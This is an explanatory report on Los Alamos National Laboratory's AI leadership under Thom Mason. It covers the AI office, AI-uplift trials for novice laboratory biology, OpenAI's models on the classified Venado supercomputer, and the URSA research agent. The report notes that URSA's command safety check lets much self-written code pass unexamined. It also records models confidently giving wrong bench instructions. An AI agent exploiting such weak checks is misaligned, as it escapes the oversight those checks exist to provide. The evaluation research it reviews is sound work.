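# Thom Mason and the AI leadership of Los Alamos National Laboratory

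## The laboratory, its director and its AI office since 2018

Thom Mason is a physicist who has directed Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico since November 2018. Los Alamos designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the US government and also does much other scientific research. Under Mason, the laboratory has set up a National Security AI Office. It has also worked with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to test whether a chatbot helps untrained people do laboratory biology, and has put OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer used for classified work. Jason Pruet, the AI office's founding director, left for OpenAI in 2025. The office is now led by Don Haynes, who has spent most of his career in the weapons programme.

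### A weapons laboratory under contract

The Manhattan Project founded the laboratory in 1943 to develop the first atomic bombs. Today it works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories. According to the laboratory's *About the Lab*, its priorities are designing and producing nuclear weapons, addressing nuclear threats and doing national security science. It is the design agency for four of the seven weapon systems in the country's on-alert deterrent: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads.

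Production mostly means plutonium pits, the fissile cores of warheads. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Lab Agenda* for fiscal 2026, the leadership commits to making at least 30 a year in 2028. When Mason's appointment became public in 2018, the target date for that rate was 2026, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports that Mason told a virtual town hall on 3 December 2025 that the laboratory was meeting its pit goals but could no longer give the number, which is classified, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

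In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, the laboratory had a budget of $5.28 billion, 16,487 regular employees and 1,378 contractors, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), compiled by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group in Santa Fe, lists $5.4 billion enacted for fiscal 2026 and a request of $7 billion for fiscal 2027. Nuclear weapons account for $6 billion of the request, or 86%. Nonproliferation accounts for $345 million, and the science programmes for about $43 million, or 0.61%.

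The Department of Energy owns the site, which covers almost 40 square miles, and Triad National Security, LLC has run it under contract since 1 November 2018. The American Institute of Physics described Triad in its policy news as a nonprofit partnership between the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that manages several national laboratories, along with some support contractors. Oak Ridge Today's *Mason named president of Triad, which will operate Los Alamos National Lab* (2018) put the contract's value at $25 billion. Its term was five years, with options for five more. The previous contractor, Los Alamos National Security, had held the job for 12 years when NNSA reopened the competition nearly a decade ahead of plan because of a series of safety and management lapses.

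Mason is president and chief executive of Triad as well as director of the laboratory. Under this arrangement the director is not a civil servant, and the American Institute of Physics' profile *Thom Mason* classes him as a contractor employee. Most of the people who work for him are also contractor employees.

### What the director answers for

Mason came from outside weapons work. He earned a first degree in physics at Dalhousie University and a doctorate in experimental condensed-matter physics, the study of how solids and liquids behave, at McMaster University. After a postdoctoral position at Bell Labs, he worked as a senior scientist at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and then joined the physics faculty at the University of Toronto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Thomas (Thom) Mason*, he then spent 19 years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee before becoming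 a senior vice president at Battelle, responsible for governance and strategy at the six national laboratories that Battelle manages or helps to manage.

At Oak Ridge, Mason was associate laboratory director for the Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator that knocks neutrons out of a metal target so researchers can use them to examine materials. He then directed the whole laboratory from May 2007 to July 2017, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post. At Los Alamos, he replaced Terry Wallace, who had been director for less than a year, and became the laboratory's 12th director.

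Soon after arriving, Mason gave an interview to the laboratory's own magazine, published as National Security Science's *Thom Mason takes the helm at Los Alamos* (2019). Oak Ridge, he said, is first of all a science and energy laboratory, whereas Los Alamos is a national security laboratory that also does science. He added that he was not "a weaponeer by training". This matters because the director personally signs a letter each year on the health of the nuclear stockpile. Mason listed four things that the letter covers:

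- the state of the existing weapons
- whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing
- whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate
- how ready the country is to resume full-scale tests if it has to

The United States does not carry out full-scale nuclear tests, so the judgement rests on computer simulation, smaller experiments and old test data. Mason said his part is to make sure the people doing the assessment have enough staff and money and are asking the right questions. Independent groups called red teams cross-check the assessment, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory in California, review each other's work.

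AI affects the third item most directly. In 2019 Mason's main long-term worry was whether scientific understanding of the stockpile would improve faster than the stockpile was changing, as weapons outlived their intended service lives and the laboratories modified them. He was counting on faster computers and better experimental data. If an AI system now designed a component or sped up a simulation, he would have to vouch for the adequacy of that system too.

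Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Leadership and Governance* web page, which has a 2026 copyright notice, still lists Mason as director, with three deputies: J. Patrick Fitch for science, Charles Nakhleh for weapons and Mark Davis for operations. The only interim appointment listed is in weapons physics, two levels below Mason.

### The National Security AI Office

Los Alamos had people working on machine learning well before it had an office for AI. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a laboratory fact sheet from August 2026, describes the office's purpose as coordinating the laboratory's "many AI efforts". It proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models, meaning models as capable as the best anywhere. The fact sheet lists a government affairs adviser as its contact, and it reads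 more like a pitch for federal money than a plan already under way.

The office's founding date is less certain. The best clue is in *Can a single AI model advance any field of science?* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), by Earl Lawrence, a statistician at the laboratory. Lawrence recalls an email from Pruet, the office's director, with an invitation to discuss who should lead the laboratory's coming investment in AI. The email arrived on the Sunday after "last Thanksgiving", and the article appeared in March 2025, so the office existed by 1 December 2024. It may be a year older, since Lawrence also writes that by the fall of 2023 the potential of AI had become too great to ignore. The laboratory quoted Pruet as the office's director on 30 January 2025, when it announced that OpenAI's models would run on Venado.

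Lawrence got the job. By the spring of 2025 he headed the AI for Mission project (ArtIMis), in which more than 100 of the laboratory's data scientists were building AI models for scientific problems, according to Dickman (2025) in *What and Why*. Pruet, meanwhile, was building partnerships with universities and technology companies so that the laboratory could apply existing models to security problems.

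That division of labour still seems to hold. In February 2026 the laboratory opened an AI Technology Laboratory to house ArtIMis. Mark Chadwick, who runs the directorate for simulation, computing and theory, cut the ribbon with two leaders of its computing and AI division, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How the Artificial Intelligence Technology Lab at Los Alamos will spark innovation* (2026). Chadwick's directorate, which is under the deputy director for science, builds the models, while the AI office sets strategy and manages outside relations. The public leadership list stops at the associate directors and omits the office, so it does not show whom the office's head reports to. Most of the office's influence probably comes from choosing partners and people, as Pruet did with Lawrence, rather than from commanding staff.

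The strategy appears in the laboratory's fiscal 2026 agenda as "AI Reasoning", one of five institutional goals, alongside subjects such as manufacturing and production. The laboratory plans a system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. One set of agents would analyse information and propose hypotheses, and another would write code, run simulations, design experiments and handle manufacturing and testing. Both could use a few models that the laboratory trains itself, for instance to predict how a material will behave. The leadership wanted demonstrations by June 2026 that would position Los Alamos to receive AI funding from NNSA.

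### From Pruet to Haynes

Pruet is a nuclear physicist. Before his role in the AI office, he led a computational nuclear physics group at Livermore, directed NNSA's Office of Engineering and ran an intelligence branch that studied foreign weapons programmes. This summary comes from the Council on Competitiveness page *Dr. Jason Pruet*, which was out of date in July 2026 because it still listed him as senior director of the Los Alamos office.

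Pruet was certainly director on 31 March 2025, when the laboratory's magazine *1663* published an interview with him, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). In a self-published profile, *Jason Pruet*, he says that he joined OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in 2025. Such profiles are weak evidence alone, but a paper dated 11 November 2025 supports this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the National Security AI Office as an affiliation for Nicholas Generous, but lists Pruet only as a "Guest Scientist" at Los Alamos. Pruet therefore gave up the directorship between April and early November 2025.

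Haynes had the job by 26 June 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), a recorded discussion in which he and Brian Spears, Livermore's AI director, questioned Mason and Livermore's director, Kim Budil. The exact day of the handover is not public, and neither is the name of anyone who may have filled in. The recording contains one more sign of where Pruet went. Budil pointed out a "Jason" in the room who had moved from the laboratories to the private sector, and the closing thanks went to "Jason for the invitation". Nobody gave his surname, but he was very probably Pruet.

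The two directors have different backgrounds. Pruet had worked in Washington and in the laboratory's simulation programme before coming to the office. Haynes, who has a doctorate in physics from the University of Florida, has been at Los Alamos since 2003, when he joined a weapons design group to work on the certification of the W76-1 warhead. He later ran the laboratory's Nevada Programs Office, which oversees its work at the former nuclear test site, including subcritical experiments (tests with nuclear material that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction). He has also examined the annual assessment as a sceptic, serving seven years on Livermore's red team and, by June 2026, four years as chair of the Los Alamos one. That history makes him a reasonable choice for an organisation that wants its weapons designers to trust AI, or to distrust it for good reasons, but nobody has said publicly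 whether this was why Mason chose him.

Haynes also leads the laboratory's part in the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to apply AI and the national laboratories' data and computers to research. A February presentation by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) lists three people from Los Alamos on the mission's technical leadership team. Haynes was one of four leads for its "lighthouse" initiatives, Lawrence shared the work on models, and Mike Lang shared the work on partnerships. Spears was the mission's technical director.

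In the March 2025 interview, Pruet credited Juston Moore, a Los Alamos colleague, with the point that the first nation to understand AI models scientifically would gain a great strategic advantage.

### Moving between a laboratory and its supplier

Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models and has also studied whether they are dangerous. Pruet, who built the laboratory's partnerships with AI companies, now works for OpenAI. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for situations like this, though the situation is not evidence that he or anyone else did something improper. Budil thinks the present rules are a bad fit.

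At the June 2026 event, she argued that the laboratories have always worked with companies either as customers or as a source of technology for the companies to sell. She said frontier AI companies are more like a university department working on the same problems, and the laboratories' best researchers want to work alongside them. But the laboratories worry about conflicts of interest, fairness of opportunity and who gets what. "I think that model is just dumb in this environment," she said. She would like company staff to work inside the laboratories and laboratory staff to work on shared problems at the companies. She said it was great that former colleagues had gone to the private sector, but that she also needs people to stay. Pruet's guest appointment at Los Alamos in late 2025 looks like a small example of such an arrangement.

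The rules she complains of have a purpose. US procurement regulations on contractors' conflicts of interest have traditionally aimed to keep conflicting roles from biasing a contractor's judgement and to prevent unfair competitive advantage. Both concerns apply here. Someone who hopes to work for an AI company may judge its model too leniently, perhaps without noticing. People who have just left a laboratory know what it needs and what its staff think of rival products, which is useful to a company that sells to it. Most laboratory staff are Triad employees, so federal legal limits on officials who leave for industry generally do not bind them, and much depends on Triad's contract and policies.

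Budil's comparison with academic partnerships is fair for research but works less well for buying and testing, because AI companies are trying to sell the laboratory something and university physicists who collaborate with it usually aren't. Mason acknowledged the problem at the same event. He said that companies selling AI tools for running an organisation approach the laboratory every day, and that the task is to work out "which one of them are not lying". Budil wants the laboratories to take a clear-eyed view of how people might misuse AI, and the public has more reason to believe a laboratory's verdict on a model if the people who reached it have no job at stake.

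Budil is probably right that the fairness rules may be too slow for joint research, but the case for keeping evaluators separate from suppliers is much stronger. A laboratory could let its staff come and go fairly freely and still bar anyone with a recent or pending job at a company from evaluating that company's models. This would preserve most of what Budil asks for.

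## Testing whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory biology, 2024 to 2026

On 10 July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, helps people with practical work in a biology laboratory. GPT-4o accepts speech and images as well as text, so someone at the bench could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next. The tasks would be harmless stand-ins for ones that could help someone make a weapon. Both organisations cited the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, which asked the Department of Energy's national laboratories to help evaluate frontier models.

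Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described a plan to assess experts, while OpenAI (2024) said the plan covered both experts and novices. The laboratory called its group responsible for AI risk the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group. In OpenAI's announcement, Nicholas Generous of Los Alamos called it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group and said it would lead the work. These are almost certainly the same group, since both names shorten to AIRTAG. Generous had joined the National Security AI Office by the time he and three colleagues published the results. None of the four listed AIRTAG as an affiliation, so its part in the finished study is unclear.

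### Knowing and doing

The partners wanted to measure "uplift", or how much more people can do because they have access to an AI system, compared with people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies that AI helps.

OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" to people looking for information relevant to biological threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*. But those people only had to write answers. As OpenAI pointed out, someone may know that a sample needs a certain analysis, and even be able to write out the steps, without being able to do it properly. Much of a biologist's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A written test can therefore overstate the danger of a chatbot, because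 a novice may fail to carry out a good plan. It could also understate the danger, because it doesn't measure any help the chatbot gives when an experiment goes wrong.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which an untrained person becomes able to carry out a complex technical task competently. They argue that the distinction matters especially in biology because lack of skill is one of the main things that stop a novice. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological materials occur in nature and the equipment is common.

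### The pilot study

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a narrower study than the one planned in 2024. It had no expert participants, and its final form used only text, with ChatGPT o1 in place of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone had to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, from a supplied piece of DNA. The task took about three days, with a pass or fail at the end of each day, and participants could make two attempts.

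When participants got stuck, a specialist helped them, for example by helping them word another prompt. This let the researchers watch more people at more stages of the work, but it makes the success rates harder to interpret. A novice working alone would have no specialist to ask, and help with prompts benefits only people with a chatbot.

Romero-Severson and colleagues report no significance tests. The p-values below come from applying Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, to their table of results.

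| Outcome | ChatGPT plus internet | Internet only | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |

The paper's text mentions one additional internet participant who succeeded on the second attempt, but the table shows two. The table is probably right, because the text also gives the internet group's final total as three.

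Most of the first-attempt gap opened on the second day, when three of five ChatGPT users passed and only one of the four remaining internet users did. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. One person in each group finished all three days but had no detectable proinsulin, and the one in the ChatGPT group was among the three who had finished on the first attempt. Two ChatGPT users and one internet user therefore finished on the first attempt and made proinsulin.

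A p-value of 0.52 means that if ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished either way, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The other two p-values are 1.0 because the total number of successes is odd in each case, so a gap of one person is the smallest possible.

The study was too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. An exact 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio on first attempts runs from about 0.2 to about 390, so the counts are compatible with ChatGPT cutting a novice's odds of finishing to a fifth or multiplying them several hundred times. Given the internet group's score on the first attempt, all five ChatGPT users would have had to finish for p to fall just below 0.05. Over two attempts, even a perfect score would have left p at 0.44.

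*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including a laboratory pilot whose details match this one, and classes the pilot's result as an underpowered trend in favour of AI. It also lists an even smaller laboratory trial, in which the AI company Anthropic found no evidence of uplift among eight people.

### How the laboratory described the result

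Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are "consistent with" skills-based uplift and that measuring it would take more participants. This is accurate, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

The laboratory had made a stronger claim five months earlier in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter item dated 2 July, which said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The word "ways" makes the claim somewhat more defensible, since the researchers did watch how people used the chatbot. But the item omits the number of participants and doesn't mention the internet-only group, so most readers would conclude that the study had demonstrated uplift. It also describes participants learning to purify insulin, which was not part of the task in the paper.

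The laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds. OpenAI provided access to the models and technical advice, but none of the four authors worked for the company. Los Alamos was not a disinterested evaluator, though, because by January 2025 it had agreed to run OpenAI's models on Venado.

### Red buttons and an easy task

The researchers learned more from the pilot about how to run such a study than about the size of any effect. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video because they expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions. Volunteers found it distracting. Some said it interrupted with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble placing the camera to show the bench. Most eventually relied on the text.

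People using the model also kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia argues in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) that a confident mistake of this kind does more harm at the bench than in a written test, because it can waste hours and tempt a novice to improvise unsafely.

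The other problem was the task. A good test of uplift needs one that almost nobody can finish without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. Most of the internet group eventually finished, although the specialists' help may have made the task look easier than it was. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone can cheaply find a task that is both hard enough and realistic. They suggest making a realistic task harder, for instance with a time limit or missing supplies.

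### Description or statistical power

This experience led the researchers to a more controversial conclusion, which they call "description over power". They think uplift studies should record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI at every stage of the task, rather than aim at formal hypothesis tests. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for such tests, that success is too hard to measure, and that nobody currently uses these studies to make a single yes-or-no decision.

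Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest making the AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the chance that someone gives up is a different quantity from the chance that someone succeeds because of AI. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only about a 63% chance of including at least one such success.

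A much larger trial, published two months after the pilot, tests the argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks without technical help. Three of the tasks modelled, with safe materials, the core of a workflow for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

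Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks (one-sided p = 0.759). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, so this trial was also underpowered. Its core tasks were too hard, whereas the Los Alamos task had been too easy. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

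Even so, the trial met many of the objections to hypothesis testing. Random assignment with enough people is the standard way to deal with differences in aptitude and motivation. The researchers also set numerical criteria for success, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. In an analysis chosen after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That leaves open whether AI helped, but it makes a very large effect unlikely, which a trial of ten people could not have shown.

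*Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (METR, 2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. AI companies used to rely partly on written tests in which models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them, so laboratory trials have become more important for judging what safeguards a model needs. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but METR sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

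There is still a good case for detailed description, because the clearest signs of help in the large trial came from partial progress, which a count of finishers misses. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. More of them also succeeded at growing human cells (69% against 55%), although that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

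Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task to partly explain why AI had not helped more. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Many people had therefore failed at a step that needed no manual skill, often after bad advice from a model. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift.

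Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that researchers should record each stage closely, but wrong to treat this as an alternative to statistical power. The reanalysis worked because the trial had both detailed records and enough participants to make the pattern meaningful. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend occasional large studies, possibly run by a consortium, whose findings would feed into cheaper tests for each new model. METR similarly proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable.

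The large trial also casts doubt on a safeguard suggested in the pilot paper, that chatbots refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a novice whom a chatbot refused could probably find a video, while students with legitimate questions would lose some help.

### Larger gains on a computer

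In the same month as the large laboratory trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which found a much bigger effect. Their 57 novices worked only on computers, answering difficult biology questions or doing programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio.

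Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of the novices showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. AI generally helped the novices, but it made no clear difference on a virology design challenge for which everyone received the key scientific paper, perhaps because finding that paper would otherwise have been much of the work.

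The two studies suggest that the models of mid-2025 raised novices' knowledge far more than their practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to a laboratory. The wrong DNA pieces in the other trial also show that laboratory failures can result from faulty knowledge. If bad advice caused much of the gap between the two results, better models could narrow it without improving novices' manual skills.

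### Since the pilot

Los Alamos does not appear to have published another uplift study. Its later biology work with OpenAI is a partnership on using AI to design proteins and catalysts, which Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* described in April 2026. For a laboratory evaluation of its later model GPT-5, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*. That evaluation measured how well the model could improve an experimental procedure over several rounds, and did not compare novices with and without AI.

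Models are now much stronger than GPT-4o and o1, so the pilot is little evidence of what a chatbot could do for a novice today. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found it highly capable on biology tests, but not distinctly better than the models just before it. Some evaluators have also begun to test what a model can do without a human. One test, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out by itself.

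Tests with people in real laboratories are still uncommon. The AI company Reflection assessed its Beam model in 2026 by asking novices to write plans for reconstructing a virus and scoring the plans on paper, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, were at an early stage.

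## OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, 2024 to 2026

Los Alamos opened Venado, the supercomputer that now runs OpenAI's models, three months before the laboratory and OpenAI announced their biology study. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with NVIDIA chips, and both companies sent representatives to the ribbon-cutting on 15 April 2024, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Venado spent about a year on unclassified science before the laboratory moved it to a classified network.

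### One machine for simulation and language models

Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a conventional processor to a graphics processor (GPU), and 920 Grace CPU superchips, which contain only conventional processors. A GPU does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits simulation, in which a physicist divides a material or a volume of gas into small cells and the computer updates every cell at each step in time. It also suits language models, which produce each word by multiplying large tables of numbers. At the December 2025 town hall that Laskey reported, Mason said that Venado was a good place to run OpenAI's models because it suits both kinds of work.

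Simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps, while language models can often use 8. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, lists Venado at 98.5 petaflops, or 98.5 quadrillion calculations a second. The figure for AI is 10 exaflops, about a hundred times as high, but it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, as TechSpot pointed out in *Los Alamos' Nvidia-powered Venado supercomputer trades accuracy for efficiency*.

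Venado ranked 11th in the world when it opened, 19th in June 2025 and, according to TOP500 (2026), 26th in June 2026. Its measured speed had not changed, but other organisations had built faster machines. The rank is a poor guide to how well a computer runs a language model, because the test uses more precise arithmetic.

The laboratory says the first, unclassified year produced breakthroughs in materials science, disease treatment and energy grid resilience, and it described some of them in a four-part series in May 2025. Mason's example at the town hall was more tentative, a promising use of AI that is still far from a treatment. He said AI could help chemists develop molecules that carry a radioactive isotope to a cancer cell, where the isotope's decay would kill the cell.

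### From the agreement to o3

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models on Venado. The laboratory would move the machine to a classified network and share it with Livermore and with Sandia National Laboratories, the third weapons laboratory. IFLScience reported that Microsoft would help OpenAI install the models. Staff at the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, including designing materials and developing quantum algorithms, but the classified work was new.

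The move was under way by 8 May 2025. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reports that Chadwick, the head of simulation and computing, said the laboratory had always meant to move Venado but had done so quickly because AI was advancing fast. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, the successor to o1, the model in the biology study, for all three laboratories.

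The fullest independent account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting Los Alamos in January 2026. The article discloses that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI. Keating writes that scientists first used o3 for a wide range of research and that Venado joined the secure network in August. He may have taken August from the date of the announcement, which put the move "earlier this year". o3 arrived only in May, so any period of open use lasted a few months at most.

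### Running a company's model behind a fence

Most people who use ChatGPT send their questions over the internet to computers that OpenAI controls. OpenAI keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without OpenAI, so AI companies guard their weights closely.

A classified network has no connection to the internet, so the model has to run on the network itself. Vox reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. Once the weights and the software that runs them are loaded, the system works much like an ordinary chatbot. Scientists type questions at their desks, and both the questions and the answers stay on the classified network.

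The laboratory therefore has a copy of the weights on site, but the terms of the arrangement are not public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI employees with security clearances help maintain the system. OpenAI cannot watch for misuse, fix faults or switch the model off remotely, so the laboratory has to do its own monitoring. In exchange, the laboratory gets some protection from its supplier, which cannot alter or withdraw the model from a distance. Early in 2026 a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic turned military use of commercial AI into a political fight. Los Alamos was not a party to it, but the feud shows why a government laboratory might want that protection.

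That protection lasts only until the laboratory needs a newer model. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has explained how the models are updated. New weights would probably have to arrive as the first ones did, on physical media and after security checks, which is slow in a field where companies release models every few weeks. The August announcement called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. An undated OpenAI page mentions only "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, and o3 appears to be the newest model either organisation has named there. If Venado still runs o3, scientists doing the most sensitive work have a much weaker model than ChatGPT subscribers do.

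The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Vox describes the records as training data for AI. The laboratory has not said publicly whether it has trained OpenAI's model on classified data. A scientist can include such data in a question without changing the model, but further training would produce new weights that might contain secrets and could not safely go back to OpenAI. Some of the laboratory's most sensitive records are on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, separate from any network that users can reach, so o3 does not have access to everything the laboratory holds.

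### What the scientists use it for

The laboratory names two main subjects for the classified work: studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium slowly damages itself through radioactive decay, and the country wants to know how long its existing pits will stay reliable. In the August announcement, Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, added three more general uses: analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better.

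Some officials have suggested uses for AI beyond maintaining the existing weapons. Mike Lang, whom Vox identifies as director of the National Security AI Office, said AI could help the laboratory find explosives that are safer to handle and components that are cheaper and easier to make. Lang seems to have run the office at some point between Pruet and Haynes. He was describing possibilities, not results, but they are a reason to doubt that AI will only help preserve the weapons as they are. A safer explosive would be a clear benefit, but it would also change the weapon, and the laboratory's director would have to vouch for it without a full-scale test.

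Public evidence that o3 has helped with any of this is thin. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Heavy use by physicists with plenty of other tools is a fair sign that they find the model worthwhile. But it does not show that their science is better or faster, and people can come to depend on a tool that is sometimes wrong. Earl Lawrence, by then the AI office's chief scientist, said the laboratory must be deliberate about how it trains the next generation, because junior scientists have traditionally learned their craft through the routine work that AI now does.

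### URSA, a research agent

Unclassified work gives a better view of what Los Alamos researchers can do with these models. URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, is an open-source system from ArtIMis, the laboratory's own AI-for-science project. Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025), in *URSA*, used OpenAI's models to run it, though it isn't clear whether anyone runs URSA on Venado. It has five agents, each a mixture of ordinary code and instructions to a language model:

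- a planning agent, which breaks a problem into steps
- an execution agent, which writes and runs code, including physics simulations
- a research agent, which searches the web and summarises what it finds
- a hypothesiser, which proposes a solution and revises it in a debate
- a literature agent, which finds scientific papers and summarises their text and figures

The agents pass work along as text. In the planning agent, one call to the language model proposes a plan and another criticises it, and this repeats until the critic approves. A third call puts the plain-text plan into a fixed format that lists, for each step, what to do, whether it needs code, what it should produce and how to judge success. The execution agent then carries out the steps in order. If its code fails, it reads the error message and tries again, and when it finishes it writes a summary for the user or the next stage.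 The hypothesiser adds a third role to the usual proposer and critic, a competitor that explains how it would beat the proposal.

Before the execution agent runs a command, a language model checks whether the command is safe. The instructions in the paper tell the model to assume that Python and Julia programs are safe because they come from a trusted source. But URSA writes many of those programs itself, so the check lets through much of the code it should examine.

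The researchers' most substantial example comes from laser fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel until some of its atoms fuse. They gave URSA a published paper on related capsules and asked it to choose a capsule's dimensions to maximise the number of neutrons predicted by Helios, a simulation program. More neutrons mean more fusion. The hypothesiser suggested a first design, and the execution agent simulated it and used the result to try to improve the design.

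URSA found a nearly optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations. Grosskopf and colleagues compared it with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that picks each new design using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results. The best of four attempts that began with 10 designs spread across the possible range needed 47 simulations to do as well. An attempt that began with 50 designs needed between 65 and 68 (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent). A reduction on this scale would be valuable for larger simulations, which can take hours or days on a supercomputer.

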